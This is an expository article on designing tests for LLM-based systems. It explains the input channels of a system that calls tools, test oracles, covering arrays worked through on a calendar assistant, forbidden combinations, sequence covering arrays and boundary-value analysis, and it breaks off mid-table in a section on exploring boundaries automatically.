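# Systematic test design for the input interfaces of AI systems: combinations, boundaries and coverage-guided fuzzing

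## What an AI system's input interface is, and why it cannot be tested exhaustively

Systematic test design is the part of software testing that deals with choosing inputs. Almost any program accepts far more inputs than anyone can run, so testers need rules for picking a few. One rule is to cover combinations of settings, and another is to test at the edges of allowed ranges. A third, called fuzzing, is to mutate inputs automatically and keep the mutants that make the program do something new. Testers developed these rules for programs whose inputs are mostly numbers, switches and file formats. A system built on a large language model takes in prompts, conversations, documents and the output of other software, and it is not obvious how far the same rules apply to these inputs.

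The *input interface* of an AI system is everything that reaches the system and that a tester can vary: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's messages, files, the definitions of the tools the model may call, the results those tools return, and settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Testers of ordinary software already define inputs this broadly. In *Moving Forward with Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Yilmaz, Fouché and colleagues count as an input anything that can affect a system's behaviour and that the tester can control.

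### Three channels

A calendar assistant might have one tool, `create_event`, which needs a title, a start time, a duration of 15 to 480 minutes and a list of 0 to 20 attendees. When a user types "Book a half-hour call with Ana on Thursday at three", the model writes a call to the tool, ordinary code creates the event, and the model reports back to the user. Input crosses three channels in this exchange.

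The model's input includes the developer's contributions as well as the user's messages and files. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that each tool definition goes into the system message and counts as input text. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes a similar step, in which the API builds a system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool configuration and any system prompt the developer supplied. The model therefore receives even a typed definition as text. Adding 49 tools unrelated to calendars changes what the model reads on every request, even if the user's words stay the same. *Function calling* advises developers to aim for fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, though it calls this a soft suggestion and recommends measuring performance with different numbers of functions.

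The channel from model to tool carries the arguments that the model writes as input for the tool. Of the three channels, this one is most like the input of an ordinary program. The developer describes the arguments in a schema, a machine-readable list of names, types and permitted values. OpenAI's strict mode makes calls conform to that schema, which prevents a missing `start` field. It does not stop the model from writing Tuesday's date for Thursday's meeting, because both are valid dates.

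The channel from tool to model carries the tool's results, and its types are again less strict. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an open specification for connecting models to outside software, allows results made of text, images, audio, links to files, embedded files or structured data. Results can also report errors. If the model asks for a 600-minute meeting, the tool can return a message that the value is out of range, and the protocol recommends passing such messages to the model so that it can correct the call and retry. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model receives only the tool's schema and results, never its code. If a developer leaves the 480-minute limit out of the tool definition, an error message may therefore be the first place it appears in the model's input.

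One user message can send traffic through the last two channels many times, since the application keeps running tools and returning results for as long as the model keeps calling them. This makes it hard to write tests in advance. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) points out that later inputs often depend on earlier outputs, so filling the blanks of a prompt template with prepared values may not be enough. In a shopping example from the Model Context Protocol, one tool creates a basket and returns an identifier, which the model has to copy into its next call. The tester cannot know the second call's correct argument until the first call has returned, unless the tester also sets the first call's reply in advance.

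Scripting replies in advance is a workable approach. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes tests from BMW and Amazon Web Services at three levels: a tool alone, a tool with a scripted stand-in for the model, and the whole agent. In one test of an assistant for drivers, the stand-in supplies the opening of the conversation, including a vehicle check, and the real model takes over when the driver asks for winter tyres next Monday. The test passes if the record of the run shows a call that lists available appointments and another that books the right one for the right reason, so nobody has to judge the wording of the reply. The approach depends on being able to insert scripted results. Testers have no obvious place to do so with tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as web search, because the developer's application never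 constructs the results.

### Tests, failures and oracles

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, describes a *test* as having four parts: an input, the program under test, the output, and an *oracle*, the rule or judge that decides whether the output is correct. The review's example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns "false". To judge that output correct, the oracle needs some source for the fact that 1900 was not a leap year.

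*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a *failure* as a result that differs from the correct result as specified. It distinguishes this from a *fault*, a defect in the program itself, which may produce many failures or none depending on the inputs. With an AI system, testers mostly have to work with failures. A misread date might come from a bug in the code around the model or equally from the model itself, where there is no faulty line of code to identify.

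To apply "as specified" in that definition, a tester needs to know the right behaviour for incomplete and contradictory requests as well as complete ones. When the calendar assistant gets a complete request, the oracle can check for one call to `create_event` with the expected arguments. If the user leaves out the time, the assistant should presumably ask for it and make no call. If the user asks for "Thursday the 14th" and the 14th is a Wednesday, it should presumably ask which day the user meant. Somebody has to settle these cases before the tests mean anything, and the oracle then needs a different rule for each kind of request. Kuhn and colleagues point out that a thousand generated inputs are little help to a tester who cannot say what the system should produce for each.

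The same input can also pass once and fail the next time. Dobslaw and colleagues cite evidence that repeated queries give inconsistent outputs even at temperature zero. They therefore distinguish an oracle that judges a single run from one that combines the verdicts of several runs. How to combine the verdicts depends on the requirement. They would fail a system that breaks a mandatory output format even once, but might accept one that is polite in most runs. A system that books the wrong day should also fail even if it does so only once.

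### From factors to actual prompts

Since nobody can run everything, the tester builds a small stand-in for the input space. A *factor* is one thing that varies, and its *levels* are the values it takes. The *input model* is the list of factors and levels, together with any combinations that are impossible or forbidden. For the calendar assistant, the input model has four factors:

| Factor | Levels |
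|---|---|
| Language | English, Spanish, Japanese |
| Request | complete, missing a detail, contradictory |
| Conversation length | 1, 10 or 50 turns |
| Number of tools offered | 1, 10 or 50 |

A turn is one user message and the assistant's response to it. The request comes in the last turn. At the higher tool counts, `create_event` is one of 10 or 50 tools.

Which combinations are forbidden depends on how the tester defines the levels. If "contradictory" includes a contradiction within a single message, every combination is possible. If it means that a later message contradicts an earlier one, a one-turn conversation cannot be contradictory, so 9 of the 81 combinations are impossible. The broader definition applies here, so all 81 remain.

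A row of levels (such as Spanish, missing a detail, 10 turns, 50 tools) is an *abstract test*, which can't be sent to a model as it is. The *concrete test* is the prompt, files and tool set written to match the row, and writing it takes many decisions. The tester must choose a topic and write nine earlier turns in Spanish, then a request such as "Agenda una reunión con Ana el jueves" (schedule a meeting with Ana on Thursday), which leaves out the time. The tester also needs 49 tools besides the one for scheduling meetings. These could be unrelated to it, such as weather and currency tools, or similar, such as `create_reminder`, `update_event` and `book_room`. Kohl and colleagues list ambiguous and overlapping tool descriptions among the causes of flawed plans in agents, so the second set may well be much harder for the model, although both satisfy "50 tools".

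This translation works better for some factors than for others. It works fairly well for language. Kohl and colleagues suggest asking the same question about events in Munich in English, German and Chinese, then checking each time for the same tool call with the same city. Wording is harder to handle. Dobslaw and colleagues distinguish variations that keep the meaning of an input from variations that change it. A rephrasing that keeps the meaning usually gives another concrete test for the same row of the input model, while a change in meaning may move the input to a different row or outside the model.

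### The size of the space

Four factors with three levels each give 3⁴ = 81 combinations. A team could run each of them ten times, for 810 runs, in an afternoon. Ten factors with four levels each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Running each once would take about 12 days at one run per second, and a 50-turn conversation takes much longer than a second.

The tool's arguments also allow many combinations. Duration can take 466 values (whole minutes from 15 to 480) and attendee count can take 21 (0 to 20), so these two fields alone allow 9,786 valid pairs. The title, start time and choice of attendees add more.

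Free text allows far more possible inputs. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of strings exactly 20 tokens long, roughly the length of one sentence, is 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴. Most of these are gibberish, but even if only one string in 10⁵⁰ made sense, about 10⁴⁴ would remain, which is still too many to test.

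AI systems differ from other configurable software mainly in what a level stands for. Other software can also have too many configurations to test exhaustively. Yilmaz and colleagues count 172 user-configurable options in a version of the Apache web server, which yield 1.8 × 10⁵⁵ configurations, and testers have long handled such numbers by sampling. But setting an Apache option to "on" fully determines that option, whereas setting the request factor to "missing a detail" leaves an enormous number of possible messages, and the model may handle some of them well and others badly. Running all 81 rows therefore exhausts the input model but not the input interface, and adding more factors would not change that.

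### Where the methods came from, and where opinions part

Combinatorial testing, boundary testing and coverage-guided fuzzing all predate language models. Researchers had studied the mathematics of covering combinations for nearly a century by the time Kuhn and colleagues wrote in 2010. Many of its earliest uses in software were checks on pairs of configuration settings, and in 1999 NIST began investigating how many settings real failures depend on. When a field accepts any number in a wide range, testers have to choose a few values to try, and Yilmaz and colleagues name boundary value analysis among the well-known ways of choosing them. Fuzzing began with testers feeding programs random input to see whether they crashed. Coverage guidance came later, when fuzzers started recording which parts of the code each input reached and using that record to choose what to mutate next.

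Advocates of combination coverage hold that most failures depend on only a few factors, so a modest table of tests can include every combination of levels for any small group of factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, a joint project with Virginia Tech, extends the case to AI and argues that assurance requires measuring how much of the input space the tests cover. Its leading example is the self-driving car, where factors such as rain, fog and lighting are easier to list than the ways of phrasing a request. Advocates of boundary testing argue that tests are most useful at limits, because behaviour changes there. Supporters of fuzzing prefer to let the system's observed behaviour guide the search rather than rely on a list drawn up beforehand. Critics of all three methods argue that text and tool calls cannot be enumerated, and that a coverage figure describes the tester's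 list more than the system. Much of the disagreement is about evidence: whether failures really depend on a few factors that someone can name, whether higher coverage finds more failures, how much a pass shows when the next run might fail, and which method finds the most failures for the same number of runs.

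## The case for covering combinations of factors

*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives an example that illustrates the claim that most failures depend on only a few factors. A medical device failed when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. Any test that combines zero altitude with a flow that low will expose the fault, so a tester does not have to try every combination of the device's settings. A set of tests that includes every pair of settings is bound to contain such a test.

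*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) argues that if every fault in a system needs at most *t* factors to trigger it, then testing all *t*-way combinations is effectively equivalent to exhaustive testing. The argument assumes that the system's behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events and that each factor has a small set of discrete values. If a factor has a wide range, the tester has to divide the range into classes and assume that the system treats all values in a class alike. The paper calls this weaker version "pseudoexhaustive". *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a NIST web page last updated in 2024, still uses the phrase "effectively exhaustive", though it adds "within reason!" and warns that nothing guarantees finding every defect.

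The method is practical because each test covers many combinations. A test of a system with 20 factors sets all 20, so it covers 190 pairs and 4,845 four-way combinations. The 2010 guide by Kuhn and colleagues gives the example of a panel of 34 on-off switches, which has 17 billion possible settings. Covering every three-way combination takes 33 tests, and covering every four-way combination takes 85.

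Even large test suites tend to leave gaps when they are written by hand. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues measured a suite of more than 7,000 tests that engineers had carefully prepared for spacecraft software with 82 inputs. For 18% of the pairs of inputs, at least one combination of values was missing from the suite.

### How many factors failures needed in conventional software

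The NIST researchers read reports of real failures and counted the conditions needed to cause each one. Kuhn and Reilly (2002), in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, read 194 reports on the Mozilla web browser (every entry marked verified, fixed and critical) and 171 on the Apache web server. In one Mozilla report, the "subscribe" window stayed blank until the user typed a search term. They counted that as one condition, since the tester only has to open the window. Wallace and Kuhn had reviewed 15 years of medical device recalls by the US Food and Drug Administration. The 2004 paper added 329 error reports from a scientific data system that NASA was still developing.

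The 2010 guide collects these results with two later ones, on network security software and on TCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance module. The figures are cumulative percentages of failures:

| System | 1 factor | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
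| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| TCAS | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

The TCAS row is weaker evidence than the others because, as NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* notes, researchers planted those errors themselves. Even so, in all six rows a few factors account for most failures, and each further factor usually adds less. Kuhn and colleagues call this the *interaction rule*. NIST (2016) reported that neither its own researchers nor others had found a failure involving more than six parameters.

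Covering all pairs would detect between 53% and 97% of failures, depending on the system. An article in LogiGear Magazine by Kuhn and three co-authors, which presents no new data on this point, describes a medical device error that needed four conditions: a demand dose administered, 31 days elapsed, the pump time unchanged and the battery charged. Tests designed to cover pairs would include that combination only by chance. The share can also vary within one system. Kuhn and Reilly cite tests of the Remote Agent, an expert system that planned spacecraft operations on NASA's Deep Space 1 mission. Covering all pairs detected 88% of the bugs that affected whether the Remote Agent found a correct plan, but only 50% of the engine interface bugs.

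Kuhn and colleagues suggest that failures may need few factors because programs contain few complicated decisions. Of 7,685 conditions in the "if" and "while" statements of avionics software, about 74% depended on a single variable, 94% on at most two and 98% on at most three. The match with the failure data is loose. Most of the failures needed more variables than the conditions did, and the guide suggests this may be because testing and use remove the simple failures first. For an AI system, this explanation applies to the ordinary code around the model. A language model's response doesn't come from a countable list of written conditions, so the case for covering combinations in the model itself has to rest on observed failures.

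The counts also have problems, which Kuhn and Reilly acknowledge. The bug reports don't say how thoroughly anyone had tested, so people may have found the easy bugs and missed the rest. Server reports often listed a whole configuration, some of which may have been irrelevant, and this would make failures look more complicated than they were. In the browser database, a single function counted as one condition even if it set several others, which would make failures look simpler. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls gave enough detail to classify. The counts are still decent evidence that most recorded failures involve few factors. They are much weaker evidence that no failure involves more than six, because a seven-factor failure would be hard to reproduce and report.

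The *LogiGear Magazine* article also provides some direct evidence from practice. It reports ten projects at six companies. In each project, one small team chose tests by hand while another used a tool to generate pairwise tests. The pairwise teams found every defect that the manual teams found, and in five projects they found more. But Justin Hunter, who ran the comparison and co-wrote the article, was chief executive of Hexawise, a test-design company, so the evidence is not independent.

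### A covering array for the calendar assistant

Tables called *covering arrays* provide this coverage. A covering array CA(*N*; *t*, *k*, *v*) has *N* rows, one for each test, and *k* columns, one for each factor. Each entry is one of *v* levels. Any *t* columns contain every one of the *v*ᵗ possible combinations at least once, and *t* is called the array's strength. The *index*, λ, is the minimum number of times each combination must appear, normally 1. An *orthogonal array* requires every combination to appear exactly λ times. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (Tzanakis, 2017) traces orthogonal arrays to work by Rao in the 1940s and describes covering arrays as a relaxation of them, since testers rarely need every combination to appear equally often.

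The calendar assistant has four factors with three levels each. There are six ways to choose two of the factors and nine combinations of levels for each choice, so the array must cover 54 pairs. Each test covers six, so nine tests could cover all 54, but only if no pair appeared twice.

A small formula achieves this. Number each factor's levels 0, 1 and 2, in the order in which the input model lists them. Let *a* and *b* each run through 0, 1 and 2, and for each choice write the row (*a*, *b*, *a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b*), replacing each sum by its remainder after division by 3:

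| Test | Code | Language | Request | Turns | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | English | complete | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0112 | English | missing a detail | 10 | 50 |
| 3 | 0221 | English | contradictory | 50 | 10 |
| 4 | 1011 | Spanish | complete | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 1120 | Spanish | missing a detail | 50 | 1 |
| 6 | 1202 | Spanish | contradictory | 1 | 50 |
| 7 | 2022 | Japanese | complete | 50 | 50 |
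| 8 | 2101 | Japanese | missing a detail | 1 | 10 |
| 9 | 2210 | Japanese | contradictory | 10 | 1 |

The formula works because any two entries of a row determine *a* and *b*, and so the whole row. For example, the pair Spanish and 10 tools appears only in test 4, because Spanish means *a* = 1, and 10 tools means that *a* + 2*b* leaves remainder 1, so *b* must be 0. The same reasoning holds for every other pair, so each of the 54 appears exactly once.

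There are four ways to choose three factors, each with 27 combinations, so there are 108 triples. Each test covers four, and no triple repeats because no pair does, so the nine tests cover 36 triples and miss 72. One of those missed is a Spanish request with a missing detail and 50 tools, because the only Spanish request with a missing detail is test 5, which offers one tool. If the assistant fails only on that triple, it will pass all nine tests. Covering every triple takes at least 27 tests, because each test covers only one of the 27 combinations of any three factors. The rows (*a*, *b*, *c*, *a* + *b* + *c*), again with remainders, reach that minimum, which is still a third of the full 81 tests.

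Suppose test 5 fails and the other eight pass. Each of its four levels also appears in two passing tests, so no single level can explain the failure if the system behaves the same way every time. Its six pairs appear in no other test, and any of them could be responsible, as could a triple. This reasoning follows the elimination rule in the 2010 guide by Kuhn and colleagues, under which testers discard every combination that also occurs in a passing test and investigate the rest. Further tests that change one factor at a time can narrow down the cause. If the failure persists when the number of turns or tools changes but disappears when the request is in English or complete, the likely cause is the combination of Spanish and a missing detail. If an input triggers a failure only on some runs, however, one passing run does not rule out the combinations it contains.

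A simpler design, *base-choice* testing, also uses nine tests. The tester picks an ordinary case, such as a complete English request with one turn and one tool, and then changes one factor at a time to each of its other levels. This makes 1 + 4 × 2 = 9 tests, which cover 30 of the 54 pairs, fewer than the covering array does. But Kuhn and colleagues, in their work on measuring coverage, cite a study of five programs with 128 planted faults in which base-choice tests found as many faults as pairwise arrays, with fewer tests. If most of a program's faults need only one unusual value to trigger them, covering more pairs will find few additional faults.

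### How large the arrays get, and how generators build them

An array of strength *t* must have at least *v*ᵗ rows, for the reason given above for triples. According to the guide, the size is usually proportional to *v*ᵗ log *k*. The number of rows therefore grows quickly with strength, fairly quickly with the number of levels, and slowly with the number of factors.

The logarithm comes from a short argument. Each combination that the tests have so far missed appears in a fraction 1/*v*ᵗ of all possible tests. An average test therefore contains that fraction of the missing combinations, and the best test contains at least as many. If the tester always adds the best test, the number of missing combinations shrinks by at least that fraction each time. This number starts at *v*ᵗ times the number of ways to choose *t* factors from *k*, so the number of tests needed is at most about *v*ᵗ times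 the natural logarithm of that product. With *t* and *v* fixed, this bound grows only as log *k*.

For pairs of on-off factors, the minimum number of tests is known exactly. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula, by which six tests are enough for 10 factors and ten for 126. The number rises quickly with more levels. Ten factors with four levels each have 1,048,576 combinations, and covering every triple takes 151 tests, according to the NIST guide. For 20 factors with ten levels each, a published array covers all pairs in 180 tests, but Kuhn and colleagues estimated in 2004 that covering all four-way combinations might take 20,000. The guide therefore recommends at most eight to ten levels per factor.

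Its smartphone example shows what each step in strength costs. Nine settings of an Android phone allow 172,800 configurations:

| Strength | Tests | Share of all configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 | 0.02% |
| 3 | 137 | 0.08% |
| 4 | 625 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 2,532 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 9,168 | 5.3% |

The guide's rule of thumb is to start with pairs and raise the strength *t* until the new tests find no failures, then perhaps raise it once more. That's sensible when a test takes a second, but even 137 tests may be too many for a team that needs people to read 50-turn conversations.

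Formulas like the one for the calendar assistant exist only for some sizes, so testers mostly rely on software. Greedy generators build the table row by row. They produce many candidate rows, score each by how many missing combinations it would add, keep the best and repeat until nothing is missing. Another family, called in-parameter-order or IPO, builds the table factor by factor. For the calendar assistant, it would start with the nine combinations of language and request, one per row. It would then add the column for turns, choosing for each row the level that covers the most missing pairs. This column adds 18 new pairs to cover and each row can cover two, so nine rows may be enough. The column for tools adds another 27 pairs, or three per row. If earlier choices leave some pairs uncovered, the generator adds a row for them.

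Neither approach guarantees the smallest possible table, but in practice an extra row or two hardly matters. Tzanakis illustrates covering arrays with a payment system the same size as the calendar example, and his array has ten rows, one more than necessary.

### Forbidden combinations

Real input models usually contain combinations that can't occur. The NIST guide describes an application that has to run on different combinations of operating system, browser, network protocol, processor and database. There are 72 configurations, and ten tests cover every pair. Some of the ten are impossible because they pair Internet Explorer with OS X or Linux. Deleting them would also lose coverage of valid pairs, such as Linux with IPv6. Instead, the tester has to tell the generator which pairs are forbidden, and it then builds a new set of tests without them. In this example, the new set has nine tests.

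A constraint can also make the table larger. Suppose the calendar team uses the narrower definition of "contradictory", which requires at least two turns. Test 6 is then impossible, and deleting it leaves five valid pairs uncovered, including Spanish with one turn. Two replacement tests cover all five: a contradictory Spanish request after 10 turns with 50 tools, and a complete Spanish request in a single turn with 50 tools. The table then has ten tests covering 53 pairs.

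Nine tests would no longer be enough. Each kind of request and each conversation length would have to appear in exactly three of the nine, once with each language. The three one-turn tests could use only complete requests and requests with a missing detail, so one of these kinds would appear in at least two of them. That kind would then have at most one test left, but it would need two, one with 10 turns and one with 50.

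Serra and colleagues study this problem for pairs of on-off factors. Finding the smallest table is easy without constraints, but it becomes NP-hard once the tester forbids some pairs, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Constraints can also imply further constraints. If a link in a search result requires the search tool, and the search tool requires network access, then a search-result link without network access is impossible, even if nobody listed that pair as forbidden. A generator that doesn't account for such implications will keep searching for a test that can't exist. Their algorithm therefore works out the implied constraints first, then finds the smallest table using integer programming, a general method for optimising whole-number choices. They say it is the first exact algorithm of this kind for the constrained problem, for which the only earlier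 exact approach was enumeration. They also offer a faster approximate method that often finds the optimum. Finding the smallest table matters most when tests are expensive. A team that can tolerate a few extra rows can keep using an ordinary generator.

### When the order of inputs matters

Covering arrays don't account for order, which is why the 2004 paper excluded software that depends on complex event sequences. This is a serious gap for AI systems because conversations are sequences. *Sequence covering arrays* fill part of it. Each test is an ordering of the same list of events, and for any *t* events, each possible order must appear in at least one test, though other events may come in between.

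For pairs of events, two tests are always enough: any ordering and its reverse. Now suppose a user of the calendar assistant sends four messages before asking for a meeting. One gives the user's time zone, one rules out Fridays, one comes with an agenda as a file and one corrects Ana's email address. The messages can arrive in 24 orders, and there are also 24 ordered triples to cover. Six tests, adapted from an example in the NIST guide, cover all of them:

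| Test | Order of messages |
|---|---|
| 1 | time zone, address, Fridays, agenda |
| 2 | Fridays, time zone, agenda, address |
| 3 | Fridays, address, agenda, time zone |
| 4 | agenda, time zone, Fridays, address |
| 5 | agenda, address, Fridays, time zone |
| 6 | address, time zone, agenda, Fridays |

If the assistant forgets the rule about Fridays only when the agenda and then the corrected address come after it, test 2 will expose the problem. Each test contains four ordered triples, so the six tests contain 24, and none appears twice. *Excess Coverage Arrays and Levenshtein's Conjecture* (2024) states the general rule that a sequence covering array needs at least *t*! tests, and one of exactly that size contains every sequence exactly once. Yuster (2020), in *Perfect sequence covering arrays*, calls an array perfect if every sequence appears equally often, as it does here.

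The savings grow quickly as the number of events increases. Ten events have 3,628,800 orderings, but the NIST guide covers every ordered triple in 14 tests and every ordered group of four in 72. Testers also used NIST's method on a real system in which an operator boots a laptop, opens an application, runs a scan and connects five peripherals. They started from a ready-made table of 12 tests, but several ran the scan before opening the application, which was impossible. After replacing the impossible orders and adding some checks of their own, they had 19 tests, compared with roughly 7,000 valid and distinct orderings.

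The order of tests can also matter if the system remembers earlier ones. In *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems*, Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker describe a file system that fails when a program writes at the end of a full file. Their six tests cover all pairs of settings but miss the fault when run in the listed order. Swapping tests 3 and 4 exposes the fault. They prove that a tester must run one complete covering array after another to have every *t*-way combination followed at some point by every other. If the calendar assistant kept a memory between conversations, running the nine-test table twice without clearing the memory would cover all 54 × 54 = 2,916 sequences of one pair of settings followed by a second.

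These designs assume that the tester controls the order of events. The tester does control when the user's messages arrive, but the assistant decides when to call a tool, so the tester can fix the order of tool results only by scripting that part of the conversation.

### The array is only as good as the input model

A covering array covers only combinations of the factors the tester listed, which is a long-standing objection to this approach. If the assistant fails whenever an attendee's name contains an apostrophe, but names aren't listed as a factor, all 54 pairs can still pass. Raising the strength to 3 or 4 would catch the failure only by accident.

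Kuhn and Reilly state two requirements for combinatorial testing to give high assurance: failures must depend on only a few factors, and testers must be able to list the relevant conditions from specifications. They found that the first clearly held for both the server and the browser, but called the second "more problematic". In the server reports, the same condition often appeared in several bugs, while in the browser reports almost every condition was unique. A browser tester with a perfect pairwise generator would therefore still have needed to list a great many conditions in advance, most of which would matter to at most one bug.

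The researchers counted factors after someone had found each failure and described what triggered it. The counts show that failures can be described briefly in hindsight, but not that a tester could have listed the right factors beforehand, as the method requires. The percentages are therefore weaker evidence than their advocates tend to acknowledge.

The usual reply is that every testing method has this problem. Kuhn and colleagues point out that any tester has to reduce a huge range of values to a few representative ones. An explicit list at least lets colleagues see what is missing, whereas the assumptions behind a folder of hand-written prompts are hard to inspect. A list is also easy to extend. When the team learns about the apostrophes, it can add a factor for names. This will probably require only a few more tests, because the size of the array grows logarithmically with the number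 of factors.

That reply is fair for missing factors but weaker for the classes within a factor. "Spanish" and "missing a detail" are classes of messages, and the argument for pseudoexhaustive testing assumes that the system treats all members of a class alike. A tester can often check the classes for a numeric field against a specification, but there is no specification for which Spanish sentences a language model will treat alike. Writing several different prompts for each row would give some indication. If they all pass or all fail, the class is probably reasonable. If the results vary, some difference between the prompts is a factor missing from the list.

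## The case for testing at boundaries

A covering array combines the levels the tester lists, but it doesn't help to choose them. The calendar tool accepts 466 durations, too many to list. *Boundary-value analysis* is a way to pick a few. It assumes that a program treats all the values in a range alike, so testing 200, 201 and 202 minutes reveals little more than testing 200. Mistakes cluster where a range ends, because the programmer has to write a condition there and can get it wrong. *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus* (Hamburg and Roman, 2025), a guide to the technique as taught for a common testers' certificate, describes the typical defects: the limit in the code is too high, too low or missing.

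A *boundary value* is an input at or next to the point where the required or observed behaviour changes. In Hamburg and Roman's example, a login name needs at least 6 characters, so behaviour should change between 5 and 6. They list ten ways to write this check with the wrong comparison sign. Testing names of 5 and 6 characters exposes eight of them. A name of 4 characters exposes one of the other two, which rejects only names of exactly 5 characters, and a name of 7 exposes the last.

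Testers have mostly relied on experience to decide how many values to test around each limit. Hiroshima University's *How many test cases are enough?* describes a method, published in 2024, that treats this choice as an optimisation problem, placing a fixed number of tests to maximise the chance of finding a defect.

Comparisons with other methods have given mixed results, and the main ones are old. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (Dobslaw, Feldt and Gomes de Oliveira Neto, 2022) cites a 1990 study in which random testing did at least as well as testing by ranges, and a 1997 study of a real software project in which boundary tests found faults more effectively than random ones. The argument for boundary testing is still convincing when a limit is written into code. If the limit is 480, for example, a random whole number between 0 and 1,000 lands on 480 or 481 only about once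 in 500 tries.

### How many tests the limits require

*Complexity of Equivalence Class and Boundary Value Testing Methods* (Arnicane, 2009) surveys 17 ways of turning ranges into tests. Those that need few tests rely on the *single-fault assumption* that failures rarely require two unusual inputs at once. Each test therefore changes one input and leaves the others at ordinary values, as in base-choice testing. Each input is tested at its minimum, just above its minimum, just below its maximum, and at its maximum. One more test gives every input an ordinary value, which makes 4*n* + 1 tests for *n* inputs. Adding the invalid values just outside each range raises the total to 6*n* + 1.

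A tester who rejects the assumption can cross all the values instead. With five valid values per input, this takes 5ⁿ tests, and with the two invalid ones it takes 7ⁿ. For inputs with one valid range each, the counts are:

| Inputs | 4*n* + 1 | 6*n* + 1 | 5ⁿ | 7ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 13 | 25 | 49 |
| 5 | 21 | 31 | 3,125 | 16,807 |
| 10 | 41 | 61 | 9,765,625 | 282,475,249 |

The single-fault assumption makes failures easier to diagnose because only one input in each test is unusual. But it is a strong assumption, since many of the failures in the NIST counts needed two or more factors. A reasonable compromise is to use the valid boundary values as levels in a covering array, so that every pair of them appears in some test. Invalid values are better tested one at a time, because if a request has both 481 minutes and 21 attendees, the tool may stop at the first error and never check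 the second value.

### The calendar tool at its limits

The tool's limits of 15 to 480 minutes and 0 to 20 attendees lead to ten values worth testing:

| Value | Required behaviour | A mistake it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| 14 minutes | reject | the minimum is missing or too low |
| 15 minutes | accept | the code requires more than 15 |
| 16 minutes | accept | the calendar rounds to quarter-hours |
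| 479 minutes | accept | the calendar rounds to quarter-hours |
| 480 minutes | accept | the code requires less than 480 |
| 481 minutes | reject | the maximum is missing or too high |
| 0 attendees | accept | the code looks up the first attendee |
| 1 attendee | accept | the code expects at least two names |
| 20 attendees | accept | the code counts the organiser as a 21st |
| 21 attendees | reject | the maximum is missing or too high |

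Testing 16 and 479 as well as 15 and 480 can expose a calendar that silently works in quarter-hours. Such a calendar would handle 15 and 480 correctly, because both are multiples of 15, but would turn a 16-minute call into a 15-minute one.

For two inputs, the formula 6*n* + 1 gives 13 tests. One of them would need a list of −1 attendees, which can't exist. According to course slides from York University, tests of invalid values may be impossible to carry out. The table also leaves out the test with 19 attendees, which is unlikely to reveal much that the test with 20 doesn't. That leaves 11 tests, including one ordinary request.

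A tester can send all these values straight to the tool, for example by calling `create_event` with a duration of 481. This is an ordinary software test that takes little time or effort. The tester can't directly set the arguments that the model writes, and can only send a message that should lead to them. "Book Ana from nine to five on Thursday" asks for exactly 480 minutes, and "from nine until one minute past five" asks for 481. In response to the second message, the model might send 481, round it to 480, split the meeting in two or tell the user that it is too long. In the last case the model never calls the tool, so the run doesn't test the tool's own limit. The tester therefore has to read the recorded arguments before counting 481 as tested.

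The tool and the assistant also need different oracles. The tool should reject 481 with a clear error, while the assistant should explain the limit to the user and presumably shouldn't book a shorter meeting without asking. The tester can also test the channel from tool to model by scripting the out-of-range error and checking what the model does next, without waiting for the model to make the mistake itself.

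### Searching for boundaries that nobody has specified

These tests start from limits that someone has stated. For software without a full specification, Dobslaw, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and Feldt (2020), in *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis*, propose searching for the places where behaviour changes. They distinguish *expected* boundaries, which come from a specification or a person's analysis, from *actual* boundaries, which exist in the running program. They use the term *boundary value exploration* for techniques that find candidate boundaries for a person to examine.

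The search looks for two inputs that are close together but produce very different outputs. Feldt and Dobslaw (2019), in *Towards Automated Boundary Value Testing with Program Derivatives and Search*, had already given a formula for scoring such pairs:

score(*a*, *b*) = *d*ₒ(*P*(*a*), *P*(*b*)) / *d*ᵢ(*a*, *b*)

Here *P*(*a*) is the program's output for input *a*, *d*ₒ is the distance between two outputs, and *d*ᵢ is the distance between two inputs. The formula adapts the derivative from calculus, which measures how fast a function's output changes as its input changes.

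The 2022 paper by Dobslaw and colleagues illustrates the score with a small function that turns a number of bytes into readable text. In these examples, the distance between inputs is their numerical difference and the distance between outputs is the difference in their length as text:

| Inputs | Outputs | Output distance | Input distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99,948 and 99,949 | 99.9 kB and 99.9 kB | 0 | 1 | 0 |
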